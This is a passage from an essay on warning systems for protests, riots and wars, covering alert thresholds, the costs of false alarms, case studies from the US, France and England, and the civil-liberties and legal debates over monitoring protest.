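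Muthiah and colleagues on the EMBERS team also describe two kinds of government analyst. Some wanted high recall because they planned to sift the alerts themselves and preferred discarding false alarms to missing correct alerts. Others wanted high precision because they used the alerts as data, for example to study whether disruptions in the world oil market led to unrest in Venezuela, and each false alarm added an error to their dataset.

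EMBERS served both groups with a last stage that merged overlapping alerts and suppressed weak ones. The developers tuned each forecasting model for precision and relied on combining several models for recall. The last stage could then let through more or fewer alerts. EMBERS also estimated each alert's quality score, out of four, based on how earlier alerts had matched real protests, and analysts could set a minimum score. Raising the minimum increased average quality but reduced recall.

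This arrangement was sensible, but an alert's expected quality is a poor guide to the importance of the event. An alert for pensioners who march in the same square every Wednesday would score very well, while a vaguer alert for a riot somewhere in the capital might fall below the minimum. The team also used the suppression stage to meet IARPA's targets for precision and recall, as well as analysts' wishes, and those targets didn't account for how much a missed protest would harm an embassy.

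Roulston and Smith argue that forecasters should publish probabilities and leave the decision to the user. Anyone who issues a yes-or-no warning has already assumed something about the user's costs, usually without saying so. This is a strong argument for showing the probability on every alert, but somebody still has to set a threshold for which alerts are worth sending.

### What preventing a war is worth

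Wars are so destructive that even a very unreliable warning might be worth acting on. In *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, Mueller and Rauh (2016) estimated that catching 90 per cent of civil wars a year ahead would take about 12 warnings for every correct one. By the cost-loss rule, acting on every warning would still be worthwhile if each intervention cost less than a twelfth of what an intervention saved when the warning was correct.

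Mueller and Rauh doubted that policymakers would accept five interventions for each success, because governments and international agencies are short of money and even shorter of attention. They calculated that waiting until people were already fighting, when the risk is no longer in doubt, would only reduce the number to three. They thought this gain was too small to justify the delay, since prevention is much harder once a war is under way.

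*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns between $26 and $75 in countries without recent violence. The estimated return was as high as $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 where violence was already intense. An earlier World Bank estimate was $16.

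The calculation uses ConflictForecast's monthly forecasts to sort countries into 12 stages, from stable peace to intense violence, and estimates from past data how often countries move from one stage to another. In a version with four broad groups, a country at very low risk has a 97 per cent chance of still being at very low risk three months later, while a country with intense violence has to pass through a period of high risk before it can return to safety. At any stage, policymakers can pay for a policy that makes a move to a worse stage slightly less likely and a move to a better one slightly more likely. The estimate includes the cost of false alarms because it counts the money spent on countries at risk, most of which do not go to war in a given year.

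The returns depend on these main assumptions:

- Policies work in 5 per cent of cases.
- They cost $3 per inhabitant a year, plus $40,000 for each death expected at that stage.
- A life is worth $900,000, and each refugee costs $100.
- A year in the most violent stage reduces a country's GDP by 9.2 per cent.
- Benefits lose 4 per cent of their value for each year that they lie in the future.

Mueller and colleagues also tried a pessimistic version, in which policies work in 2 per cent of cases and cost $200,000 per expected death. The benefits of prevention still exceeded its costs at every stage when they counted lost GDP. Without GDP, this was true in only four of the 12 stages, and the argument for acting before any violence was generally weaker. They estimated the GDP losses with regressions that compare the same countries in different stages, and they accept that reverse causality is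 a valid concern. If a collapsing economy helps to start a war, some of the loss would have happened even without the war.

The assumed price of prevention also looks low. As evidence that economic policy can reduce violence, they report that conflict deaths fell by about 9 per cent after a government's budget balance improved by at least 1.5 per cent of GDP more than forecasters had expected. Funding such an improvement with grants would cost about $10 per inhabitant in Chad and $100 in Libya. They reply that the grants would have other benefits, and that prevention before any violence breaks out would be worthwhile even if it cost more than $200 per inhabitant a year.

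The 5 per cent figure is harder to defend or attack because it is an assumption about policies in general, not a measurement of any particular one. The researchers call their assumptions conservative because a study of power-sharing agreements suggested that violence could fall by nearly half. Quoting "$75 for every dollar" as a fact would be unwise. The broader conclusion is more convincing. If prevention is cheap and works even occasionally, a government can afford a great many false alarms about war.

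In *If You Only Have a Hammer*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) modelled the choice between acting early to prevent a conflict and calming it later. They found that prevention had substantial benefits, but that these depended critically on using forecasts systematically, which they valued at more than 60 per cent of GDP. Better ways to calm a conflict reduced the incentive to prevent one, because a missed conflict would then do less damage, while prevention increased the incentive to calm conflicts that broke out anyway.

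### When people stop listening

So far, each false alarm has cost only $C$. In Aesop's fable, it also makes the next warning less effective, because after two or three false alarms the villagers stay at home. Roulston and Smith added this to the cost-loss rule. If people act on a share $q$ of warnings, the expected cost after a warning is

$$qC+(1-q)\,pL$$

In their simplest version, people heed warnings more often when the forecaster sets a higher threshold, and $q$ is equal to the threshold. If the forecast probabilities again range evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and $c=C/L$, the best threshold is

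$$p^*=\frac{2c+\sqrt{4c^2-6c+3}}{3}$$

For the villagers, with $c=0.1$, this comes to 59 per cent instead of 10. Putting their $60 and $600 into the model gives the average cost per forecast:

| | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No warnings | $300 |
| Threshold of 10%, everybody responds | $57 |
| Threshold of 10%, people tire of false alarms | $276 |
| Threshold of 59%, people tire of false alarms | $199 |

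Raising the threshold helps, but the forecast still loses more than half its value. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60 per cent threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith thought this looked too high on costs alone, but that imperfect compliance might justify it.

Even so, a high threshold may do little to improve warnings of riots or wars. When the researchers assumed that confident forecasts were rare and that people were very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold cut costs by less than 5 per cent, because the forecaster rarely had a warning strong enough to persuade anyone. They suggest that people would respond better if they understood that even warnings based on perfect probabilities include false alarms.

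They also admit that the link between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood and may depend on what people's neighbours do. More recent weather research, such as *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, also allows for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. An intelligence analyst who gets alerts every day may react differently from a family deciding whether to leave home before a storm, so the weather models cannot be used to set a threshold for unrest alerts.

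### Small misses and disasters

Recall counts every missed event equally. In the Bolivian data, a day with one of the six routes closed counts the same as a day with all six closed. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti cite an estimate that a month of continuous roadblocks costs the country 4 per cent of its GDP, and reports that the price of basic foods has tripled during some blockades. A model could catch nearly all the minor closures, miss the start of a month-long blockade and still have high recall.

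A user who can estimate the probability $p_k$ and the loss $L_k$ for several possible outcomes should act when the expected loss is greater than the cost:

$$\sum_k p_k L_k>C$$

Suppose a response costs $30,000. A 5 per cent chance of a riot that would do $1 million of damage justifies the response, because the expected loss is $50,000. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a march that would cost local shops $20,000, the expected loss is only $10,000 and the response isn't worth its cost. A system that sent an alert for every event with a probability above 30 per cent would flag the march but not the riot.

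Some users also care more about avoiding ruin than about their average costs. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compares these two aims for a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and does ten times as much damage as it costs to guard against. The following figures set the damage at $1,000:

| Aim | Quiet days with a false alarm | Events caught | Average monthly cost |
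|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 8% | 47% | $813 |
| Smallest losses in the worst months | 23% | 75% | $993 |
| No warnings, for comparison | 0% | 0% | $1,000 |

The more cautious user saves almost nothing on average but is much less likely to have a month of very large losses. Accepting the extra false alarms is like buying insurance, which is a good argument for high recall if the user is a small shop that one riot could bankrupt. A chain with 500 shops can absorb the loss of one and would do better to aim for the lowest average cost.

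Stephenson also argues for high precision when events are very rare, with far fewer warnings than events. Alerts reduce average costs only if their precision is higher than the cost-loss ratio, and forecasts usually catch a smaller share of events as these become more extreme. However, he assumes that the cost-loss ratio cannot shrink towards zero as events become rarer. If a war costs thousands of times as much as an attempt to prevent it, a precision of 1 per cent may be enough.

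### Who pays for the mistakes

The cost-loss rule works best when the same party pays for the response and suffers the loss, as a haulage company does. In policing, these are usually different people. Suppose sending extra officers to a march costs $20,000 and would prevent $200,000 of damage if a riot broke out. The threshold is then 10 per cent. But a heavy police presence may frighten people away from a lawful protest. If that harm is valued at another $40,000, the threshold rises to 30 per cent.

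Being too frightened to demonstrate is a harm with no market price, so it is easy to overlook. The police pay for overtime, marchers face the intimidation, and residents and shopkeepers suffer most from a riot. A police chief will set the threshold too low if they expect blame for every riot but never for an unnecessary cordon, and too high if they worry only about the overtime budget, which leaves shopkeepers more exposed to riots.

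Correct alerts can also harm marchers. If EMBERS forecast a peaceful march and the march took place, the alert counted as a hit, regardless of how the police behaved. Muthiah and colleagues point out that governments can learn from protests how strongly people feel about an issue, which elections and opinion polls measure badly, because marching takes far more effort than answering a pollster. A police response that keeps people at home therefore deprives the government of this information as well as harming those who wanted to march.

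Muthiah and colleagues accept that both democratic and undemocratic governments could abuse such forecasts, and see transparent and accountable democracy as the safeguard. That safeguard offers little protection to protesters in countries without such a democracy. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti say that their system is only for planning transport and that nobody should use it to criminalise protest. Criminalisation is a real concern in Bolivia, where the constitution protects freedom of assembly but gives no right to block public roads, and there have been several proposals to punish people who block them.

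Users can reduce some of these conflicts by matching the response to the probability. A haulage company might phone its drivers when the risk reaches 20 per cent, delay loading at 40 and reroute heavy cargo at 60. A city might first call the organisers, then put officers on standby out of sight, and send them to the square only on much stronger evidence. High recall makes sense for the first step, which is cheap and bothers nobody, but high precision matters more when a response is expensive or hard to reverse, or restricts other people's freedom.

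An analyst who earns $50 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each alert costs $12.50 per alert. If only one alert in 100 is useful, that one has to save at least $1,250 to cover the cost of reading them all, which is very little compared with the cost of a riot. But the analyst will run out of time long before the budget is spent, so somebody has to decide which alerts to read first. Ranking them by expected loss is better than ranking them by how likely they are to be right.

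## What happens after a warning

An analyst who picks out the right alert still has to persuade somebody to act on it. Four cases from the United States, France and England show what can happen next. In each case the date was public beforehand, so the difficulty was judging how many people would come, what they would do and who should respond.

### The US Capitol, January 2021

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the Capitol in Washington while Congress was confirming his election defeat. Trump had invited them to the city in a tweet on 19 December, so a large rally was predictable. There were also signs that it could turn violent. The FBI and the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) knew of some online threats in December, according to WUSF (2023), a public radio station. On 2 January Parler, a social network popular with the American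 right, forwarded the FBI a user's post that warned "don't be surprised if we take the #capital building", as quoted by Common Dreams.

Just Security's *FBI, DHS Failed to Take Jan. 6 Threats Seriously, Senate Report Says* recounts that other tips described plans to come armed, and that people were sharing maps of the tunnels under the Capitol. On 4 January, senior Justice Department officials noted posts about occupying federal buildings and "invading the Capitol". Yet on the morning of 6 January, a senior watch officer at DHS wrote that there was "no indication of civil disobedience".

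*Capitol Attack* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that all ten federal agencies it reviewed had identified potential threats of violence before January 6, 2021. Two of them, the FBI and the Capitol Police, had identified credible threats. An earlier GAO report counted 26 threat reports that selected agencies had written about that day. But some agencies did not fully process or share what they had. The FBI did not follow its own rules for handling certain referrals from social media platforms, so some tips never became reports that others could read (Roll Call, *Watchdog report pans Capitol Police over Jan. 6 threat sharing*, 2023).

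Even within the Capitol Police, the warnings conflicted. An assessment of 3 January said Congress itself was the target. The department's daily reports for 4 to 6 January rated the chance of civil disobedience between "remote" and "improbable", so a commander who read only those would have prepared for an ordinary demonstration.

*Planned in Plain Sight*, a 2023 report by staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, also blamed federal agencies for the intelligence failure. Habit may have contributed. Most agencies looked for threats the same way they had for the racial justice protests and pro-Trump marches of 2020, according to HSToday's *Federal Agencies Identified Some Threats but Failed to Fully Process and Share*. Another cause, according to the DHS inspector general in 2022, was that analysts in the department's intelligence office had become reluctant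 to report on online threats after heavy criticism of their work on the 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon. The office published no intelligence report on the threats to the Capitol until 8 January.

Unlike the analysts, the investigators knew which posts to look for. Judging how clear the warning was would require knowing how many equally explicit posts about other demonstrations were not followed by violence. Still, these posts named a building, and others contained maps of it. Under the cost-loss rule, that was enough to justify more officers and a stronger fence, because they cost very little compared with the damage from an attack on Congress.

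### Two million sign-ups in Nevada

In June 2019 a young Californian, Matty Roberts, created a Facebook event called "Storm Area 51, They Can't Stop All of Us". He invited people to meet on 20 September near a secret air base in the Nevada desert and run past the guards to look for aliens. Roberts meant it as a joke, but more than two million people clicked "going" and another 1.5 million clicked "interested".

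The authorities could not be sure that everyone was joking. The Air Force warned people to stay away, and Lincoln County, which has about 5,000 people, drafted an emergency declaration and arranged help from other agencies. On the day, about 1,500 people went to two festivals nearby, roughly 150 of them reached the gates of the base, and police arrested a few people.

About one person came to the gates for every 13,000 who signed up. The official warnings may have deterred some visitors, but they can't account for a gap that large. Signing up took one click, whereas attending meant a long drive to a place with almost no hotels, water or petrol. The event page gave the right date and place but was useless as a forecast of turnout. Campsite bookings would have been a much better guide, because people had to pay for them.

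### France, October 2026

The French protests of October 2026 began with an online post that was easy to dismiss. On 11 September, Europeans TODAY's *Will France's Gilets Jaunes return on 17 October?* (2026) reported that people were calling for nationwide demonstrations against rising fuel prices. The *gilets jaunes*, or yellow vests, had led a long wave of protests over fuel prices from 2018.

According to Dekens (2026), in *From TikTok to the Streets?*, the date came from a TikTok video by a user with no known connection to the yellow vests. New or renamed accounts then repeated it, with AI-generated posters that made it look as if a national campaign already existed. On 18 September, Carbonnet (2026), in *Appel à manifester le 17 octobre*, reasonably asked whether there was anything real behind the trend.

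Three days later, students began protesting outside a secondary school in Créteil, near Paris, over teacher shortages and the state of school buildings. By 1 October the interior ministry had counted 1,027 affected schools, 222 of them blockaded, according to *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (Mushro, 2026).

Dekens, a specialist in investigations that use public sources, published his assessment on 9 October, eight days before the protests. He called 17 October a "potential convergence point", but said it was not yet a coherent national movement. He rated the online story as mature, practical mobilisation as established, and convergence between the groups as only emerging. He argued that separate groups beginning to share places, logistics or anger about the same incident would be a more important warning sign than more views on social media.

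Several well-known yellow vests who had been sceptical changed their minds because of the student protests, and by 16 October they were urging people to join, according to L'Internaute's *Les Gilets jaunes de retour ?* (2026). On the morning of the 17th, L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 17 octobre* (2026) presented a map of 1,200 meeting places.

Dekens therefore deserves credit for identifying a useful indicator in advance. But neither his main judgement nor his ratings included a probability or an expected turnout, so they would also have been compatible with a quiet Saturday. The authorities did give numbers, which makes their forecast easier to check:

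| | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marches | About 80 | 110 |
| Marchers outside Paris | 60,000 to 110,000 | About 440,000 |

LCP's *Manifestation du 17 octobre* (2026) reports that the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, gave the expected number of marches the day before. The turnout forecast came from a police intelligence note described in RTL's *Manifestation du 17 octobre* (2026). The figure for actual turnout is Nuñez's own count of 550,000 people, 110,000 of them in Paris, from Xinhua's *Manifestations en France* (2026). The CGT, a trade union, put the total at 800,000.

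So the forecast was reasonably close on the number of marches, but too low by a factor of at least four on the number of marchers outside the capital. Nuñez had also warned that far-left groups might cause damage in large cities. On the day, people looted and burned shops and town halls. Almost 1,000 members of the security forces were injured, and police made more than 2,500 arrests, according to Geo News' *French interior minister admits police 'lost control' of protests* (2026). About 60,000 officers were on duty, which Nuñez admitted was too few. He offered to resign, but President Emmanuel Macron refused.

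The government had five weeks to prepare for the protests. Carbonnet (2026) wrote two days afterwards that the calls had been circulating for more than a month and that the government seemed to have underestimated the anger behind them. Public Sénat's *Violences du 17 octobre* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, accepted that the intelligence services had failed to anticipate the scale of the protests. In November Nuñez said his mistake was not to have brought officers back from leave early, according to Observador's *Ministro do Interior francês assume fracasso do dispositivo de segurança nos protestos* (2026).

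Forecasters could not have told the French case from the Nevada one by online attention alone. But the French protesters only had to reach their nearest town centre, and they had watched students fill the streets for nearly four weeks. When a proposed date spreads widely online, forecasters should ask how easy it is to attend and whether anybody is already protesting.

### England, August 2024

After the Southport knife attack of 29 July 2024, false rumours about the attacker's identity spread online, and riots followed in many English towns. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, criticised the late national mobilisation of police in its first report. Its second report, published in May 2025, dealt with online intelligence. The inspectorate concluded that police forces had not kept up with the speed of online communication and needed more people and better tools to follow it. It found no convincing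 evidence that any one group had planned and coordinated the disorder, so even perfect monitoring of known extremist organisations would have missed much of it.

One warning was a list of more than 30 addresses that circulated on Telegram in the first days of August, with a call to gather at them at 8 pm on Wednesday 7 August. Most were law firms and advice centres that helped immigrants. The police, the press and the lawyers saw the list. Police chiefs prepared for more than 100 gatherings and had about 6,000 officers with riot training available. Law firms sent their staff home, and shopkeepers boarded up their windows. Also on 7 August, a court in Liverpool sentenced rioters from the previous week to up to three years in prison, which made headlines nationwide.

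That evening, thousands of anti-racist demonstrators filled the streets in London, Brighton, Bristol and other cities. Few rioters appeared, and there was little disorder. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of London's police, credited a show of force by the police and a show of unity by local people.

He may have been right. But whoever wrote the list may also have had no followers ready to act on it, and then the evening would have been quiet even without police. Either way, a scorer who compared the list with the event record would count more than 30 false alarms.

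### When a good warning looks like a false alarm

Weather forecasters rarely have this problem, because boarding up a window does not stop the storm. People who respond to a warning of a riot are usually trying to stop the riot, so a successful response removes the evidence that the warning was right. Suppose that two systems each issue 100 alerts, and police respond to all of them:

| | System A | System B |
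|---|---|---|
| Riots if nobody had responded | 80 | 20 |
| Riots that the response prevented | 60 | 0 |
| Riots in the event record | 20 | 20 |

System A is an excellent forecaster whose users prevented 60 riots, while system B achieved nothing, but both have a measured precision of 20 per cent. In general, if $p$ is the share of alerts that an event would follow without any response, $q$ the share of alerts that people act on and $e$ the share of events that acting prevents, then

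$$\text{measured precision}=p\,(1-qe)$$

provided that people are equally likely to act on correct and mistaken alerts. For system A, this is $0.8\times(1-0.75)=0.2$.

Responding to warnings also worsens probability scores. If system A gave every alert a probability of 80 per cent, its Brier score would have been 0.16 without a response. With the response it is 0.52, about twice the 0.25 it would get by answering 50 per cent every time. If the developers then retrained the system on the event record, it would learn that explicit threats are followed by quiet evenings, and it might stop issuing alerts just when users had begun to benefit from them.

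EMBERS largely avoided this problem because it sent its alerts to a research agency and to its scorers, neither of which could deploy police in response. This made it a good test of forecasting, but not of whether warnings help.

A warning can also change what protesters do. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told randomly chosen students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students planned to join a pro-democracy march. Those who had underestimated the number became less likely to go. A published forecast of a huge turnout might therefore reduce it. In England, the Telegram list had the opposite effect on opponents of the riots, who used it to learn where to gather.

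The French protests continued after 17 October, which gives another example. Lecornu had promised a massive police presence for the following Saturday, and RTL's *On interviendra dès qu'il y aura dégradation* (2026) confirmed the reinforcement that morning. The lower turnout figures for the first two Saturdays come from the ministry and the higher ones from the CGT:

| | 17 October | 24 October | 31 October |
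|---|---|---|---|
| Marchers | 550,000 to 800,000 | 410,000 to 800,000 | 320,000 to 500,000 |
| Arrests | About 2,400 | 768 or 1,314 | 565 |
| Injured officers | Almost 1,000 | 53 | No figure |

The arrest figures for 17 October come from Euronews' *Paris flares up again as Macron admits intelligence failures* (2026), and the later figures from L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 24 octobre* (2026) and *Manifestations du 31 octobre* (2026). Injuries among officers fell by about 95 per cent in a week, much faster than turnout. The extra police probably helped. But the school holidays had also just begun, many of the most violent people may have been in custody, and a day as bad as the 17th would probably have been followed by a calmer one anyway.

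RTL's *Au prétexte d'Halloween* (2026) reports that on 29 October Nuñez told the prefects, who represent the state in each region, that there was a "very high" risk of urban violence on the 31st. It is hard to say whether he was right, because police made 565 arrests, which is a lot for an ordinary Saturday but far fewer than two weeks before. For anyone to score the warning, he would have had to define "urban violence" in advance. They would also need a rule for choosing between sources, since even L'Internaute gave two different arrest totals for 24 October.

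### Telling prevention from a false alarm

The simplest remedy is to record how people responded. Before the outcome was known, users would note when they received each alert, who decided on a response and what the response was. They would also record signs that a riot nearly happened, such as weapons seized, coaches turned back or the number of people who came to a listed address and left. If police had stopped carloads of armed men outside 20 of the addresses on the English list, few people would call the list a false alarm.

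Records of police responses and later riots can mislead if police respond mainly to the most serious alerts. Riots might then follow 30 per cent of the alerts that got a response and 20 per cent of those that didn't, even if the responses prevented many riots. Analysts should therefore compare alerts with and without a response that had the same forecast probability, which is another reason to give each alert a probability.

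Comparison places provide better evidence. Suppose that in towns on the list, the share with disorder fell from 40 per cent on earlier nights to 5 per cent on 7 August, while in similar towns not on the list it fell from 30 to 5 per cent. The listed towns improved by an extra 10 percentage points:

$$(5-40)-(5-30)=-10$$

These figures are invented. The real comparison would be difficult because police prepared nationwide and everyone could read about the prison sentences. If the response also affected the comparison towns, the calculation would understate its effect.

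A fixed threshold makes it fairer to compare towns that get police reserves with towns that don't. If police send reserves to every town with a forecast riot risk above 30 per cent, towns at 29 and 31 per cent face almost the same danger, but only those at 31 get reserves. If those towns then had far fewer riots, that would be good evidence that the reserves work, at least for towns with that level of risk. This requires many forecasts near the threshold, though, and the police have to follow the rule consistently.

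The strongest study design is to choose responses at random. Nobody should withhold protection from a threatened mosque for an experiment, but police often have to choose between responses that both seem reasonable, such as placing officers in the square or keeping them out of sight nearby. They may also have fewer teams than alerts of equal risk, in which case a lottery is as fair as any other rule. In Minneapolis in the late 1980s, Sherman and Weisburd randomly assigned extra patrols to half of 110 high-crime street corners and found modest reductions in calls about crime.

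The main obstacle is the small number of cases. If riots follow 20 per cent of alerts under one response and 10 per cent under another, researchers would need about 200 alerts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 2 and 1 per cent, they would need about 2,300 in each. Wars are too rare for this, and the addresses on the English list would not count as 30 separate cases because one national wave of events affected them all. For most warnings of serious violence, careful records and comparisons with other places are likely to be the best evidence available.

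### The case against monitoring protest

Critics object to how these systems present protest, as well as to their mistakes. Grill (2021), in *Future Protest Made Risky*, examined research papers and commercial products for predicting unrest from social media and argued that they turn protest into a risk for governments and companies to manage. The categories described earlier give this argument some support. EMBERS counted both a peaceful march by pensioners and a riot as civil unrest, and an analyst who receives both as "alerts" may come to treat both as dangers.

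There is also evidence of misuse. In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union published records about Geofeedia, a Chicago company that mapped social media posts by location and sold the service to more than 500 police forces and other public bodies. The company had advertised the service for monitoring protests against police violence. According to Geofeedia's own account of the 2015 unrest in Baltimore, police compared photographs from social media with face-recognition records, found people with outstanding warrants and arrested them directly from the crowd. Twitter, Facebook and Instagram cut off Geofeedia's access to their data, and the company soon laid off about half its staff.

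Other companies have continued this kind of work. The Intercept reported in March 2025 that Dataminr had alerted Los Angeles police to dozens of protests over the war in Gaza, some before they took place. *Stop the Chill* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists examples that affected people across the political spectrum. In 2021 a unit of the US Postal Service tracked posts on Parler and Telegram about protests against lockdowns and 5G masts. In 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE asked companies for AI tools that classify the sentiment of posts, and the State Department announced that it would use AI to check the accounts of foreign students.

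Mushro's main example is Tsunami Democràtic, a Catalan movement that shut down Barcelona's airport in October 2019 and blocked a motorway at the French border for 30 hours. Its manifesto committed members to non-violence. Spanish police described it as a criminal organisation that promoted terrorist attacks, and the software site GitHub removed its app at their request. A terrorism investigation lasted nearly five years and collapsed in 2024 without a conviction. Blocking an airport is not terrorism merely because it harms travellers, though that harm gives a government good reason to want warning of it.

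The movement's app also shows how organisers adapt. New users could activate it only by scanning a code from an existing member, and it revealed the location of each action shortly before the action began. If the police use warnings heavy-handedly, later warnings tend to be worse, because people who expect their announcements to be used against them will give less notice.

The danger is greatest where courts and newspapers cannot restrain the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study did not examine forecasts, but a government that uses face recognition to arrest people after a protest could also use forecasts to arrest them before one.

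### Evidence of self-censorship

People may also say less online because they think somebody is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney studied views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects around June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Views dropped suddenly and a rising trend became a falling one, which suggests that some people were nervous about even reading on these subjects.

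Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, asked 255 participants whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they believed most others disagreed with them. The effect was strongest among those who thought surveillance was justified.

Fear does not always silence a whole population. *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020) found that well-known critics posted less dissent after the Saudi state imprisoned them, but their followers did not fall silent, and some became more critical.

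None of these studies tested a forecasting system, and a monthly forecast for a whole country may frighten people less than the Snowden leaks did. City-level alerts that name a group of participants are closer to what the studies measured. Frightening people could also make forecasters' own work harder, because Kuran argues that the more people hide their opinions, the harder a revolt is to foresee.

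### The case for forecasting

Defenders reply that many people besides the police need to know about a march or a riot. Hospitals can call in staff, bus companies can change routes, and a city can keep two hostile marches apart. After the looting in France, the head of the chambers of commerce expected hundreds of millions of euros in damage at more than 2,000 shops, many of them presumably small businesses. In England, the people most at risk on 7 August were immigrants and their lawyers. They used the warning to get out of the way, and a police force that refused on principle to read public threats would have failed them.

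The EMBERS team also hoped that officials would deal with grievances before people felt they had to march. This is the most attractive argument for forecasting, but it has the least evidence. In France, five weeks would have been enough time to at least begin talks about fuel prices and schools. But officials seldom need a forecast to learn that people are angry about prices, and a system that gives only a date and a place encourages them to think first about policing.

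The case for early warning is stronger with armed conflict. VIEWS and ConflictForecast publish forecasts that anyone can read, covering countries and areas without naming individuals. An aid agency can use them to store food or plan for refugees, and they seem unlikely to help a secret police force, which already knows its own country better. Their weakness is that people may not act on them. In its report on the Stockholm conference, the Center on International Cooperation asks what trust, accountability and political will are needed to turn warnings into action, none of which forecasting models provide.

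Much of the dispute is about how warning systems are designed. Public alerts give organisers the same information as the police and let outsiders check how often the alerts are wrong. A system can also delete usernames once it has counted the posts, leave out ethnic and political labels, and send warnings of peaceful marches to the transport authority instead of the riot police. These choices remove some detail, but the warnings remain nearly as useful to hospitals and shopkeepers.

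### Legal limits in 2026

American law protects speech strongly but does little to stop officials from reading it. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their rights to free speech and assembly, but makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. Federal rules for shared police intelligence databases require reasonable suspicion of a crime before a force stores information about someone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue over the army's surveillance of protests merely because knowing about it discouraged them from speaking, so self-censorship alone is rarely enough to bring a case.

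Officials can also think the law is stricter than it is. The FBI's rules let agents read public social media posts for an authorised purpose, but not solely to monitor protected speech. Yet two months after the attack on the Capitol, a senior FBI official told senators that monitoring public conversations on social media was outside the bureau's authority.

European law protects personal data more strongly. Police in the EU may process information that reveals political opinions only when strictly necessary. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that use only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. Neither rule prevents a forecast that people will gather in a certain square on Saturday. In France, the intelligence services may put spyware on a phone to prevent collective violence that seriously threatens public peace, but they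 need the prime minister's authorisation, and an independent commission gives its opinion first.

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled for protesters in two relevant cases. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), it found that British police had violated an elderly peace campaigner's privacy by keeping records of the demonstrations he attended. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a man who had protested peacefully and alone. Moscow police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel and, he argued, used face recognition to identify and trace him. The court held that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression, although Russia had by then left the Council of Europe.

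Most of these limits protect identifiable people, so a system that stores no names can avoid many of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a different kind of limit, in which Congress would bar police forces that receive federal money from using AI to score the sentiment of whole populations' posts. Such a ban probably wouldn't hinder forecasters much, because public calls to march have been better evidence of a coming protest than general expressions of anger, and a program can search for a date and a meeting place without scoring anybody's opinions.
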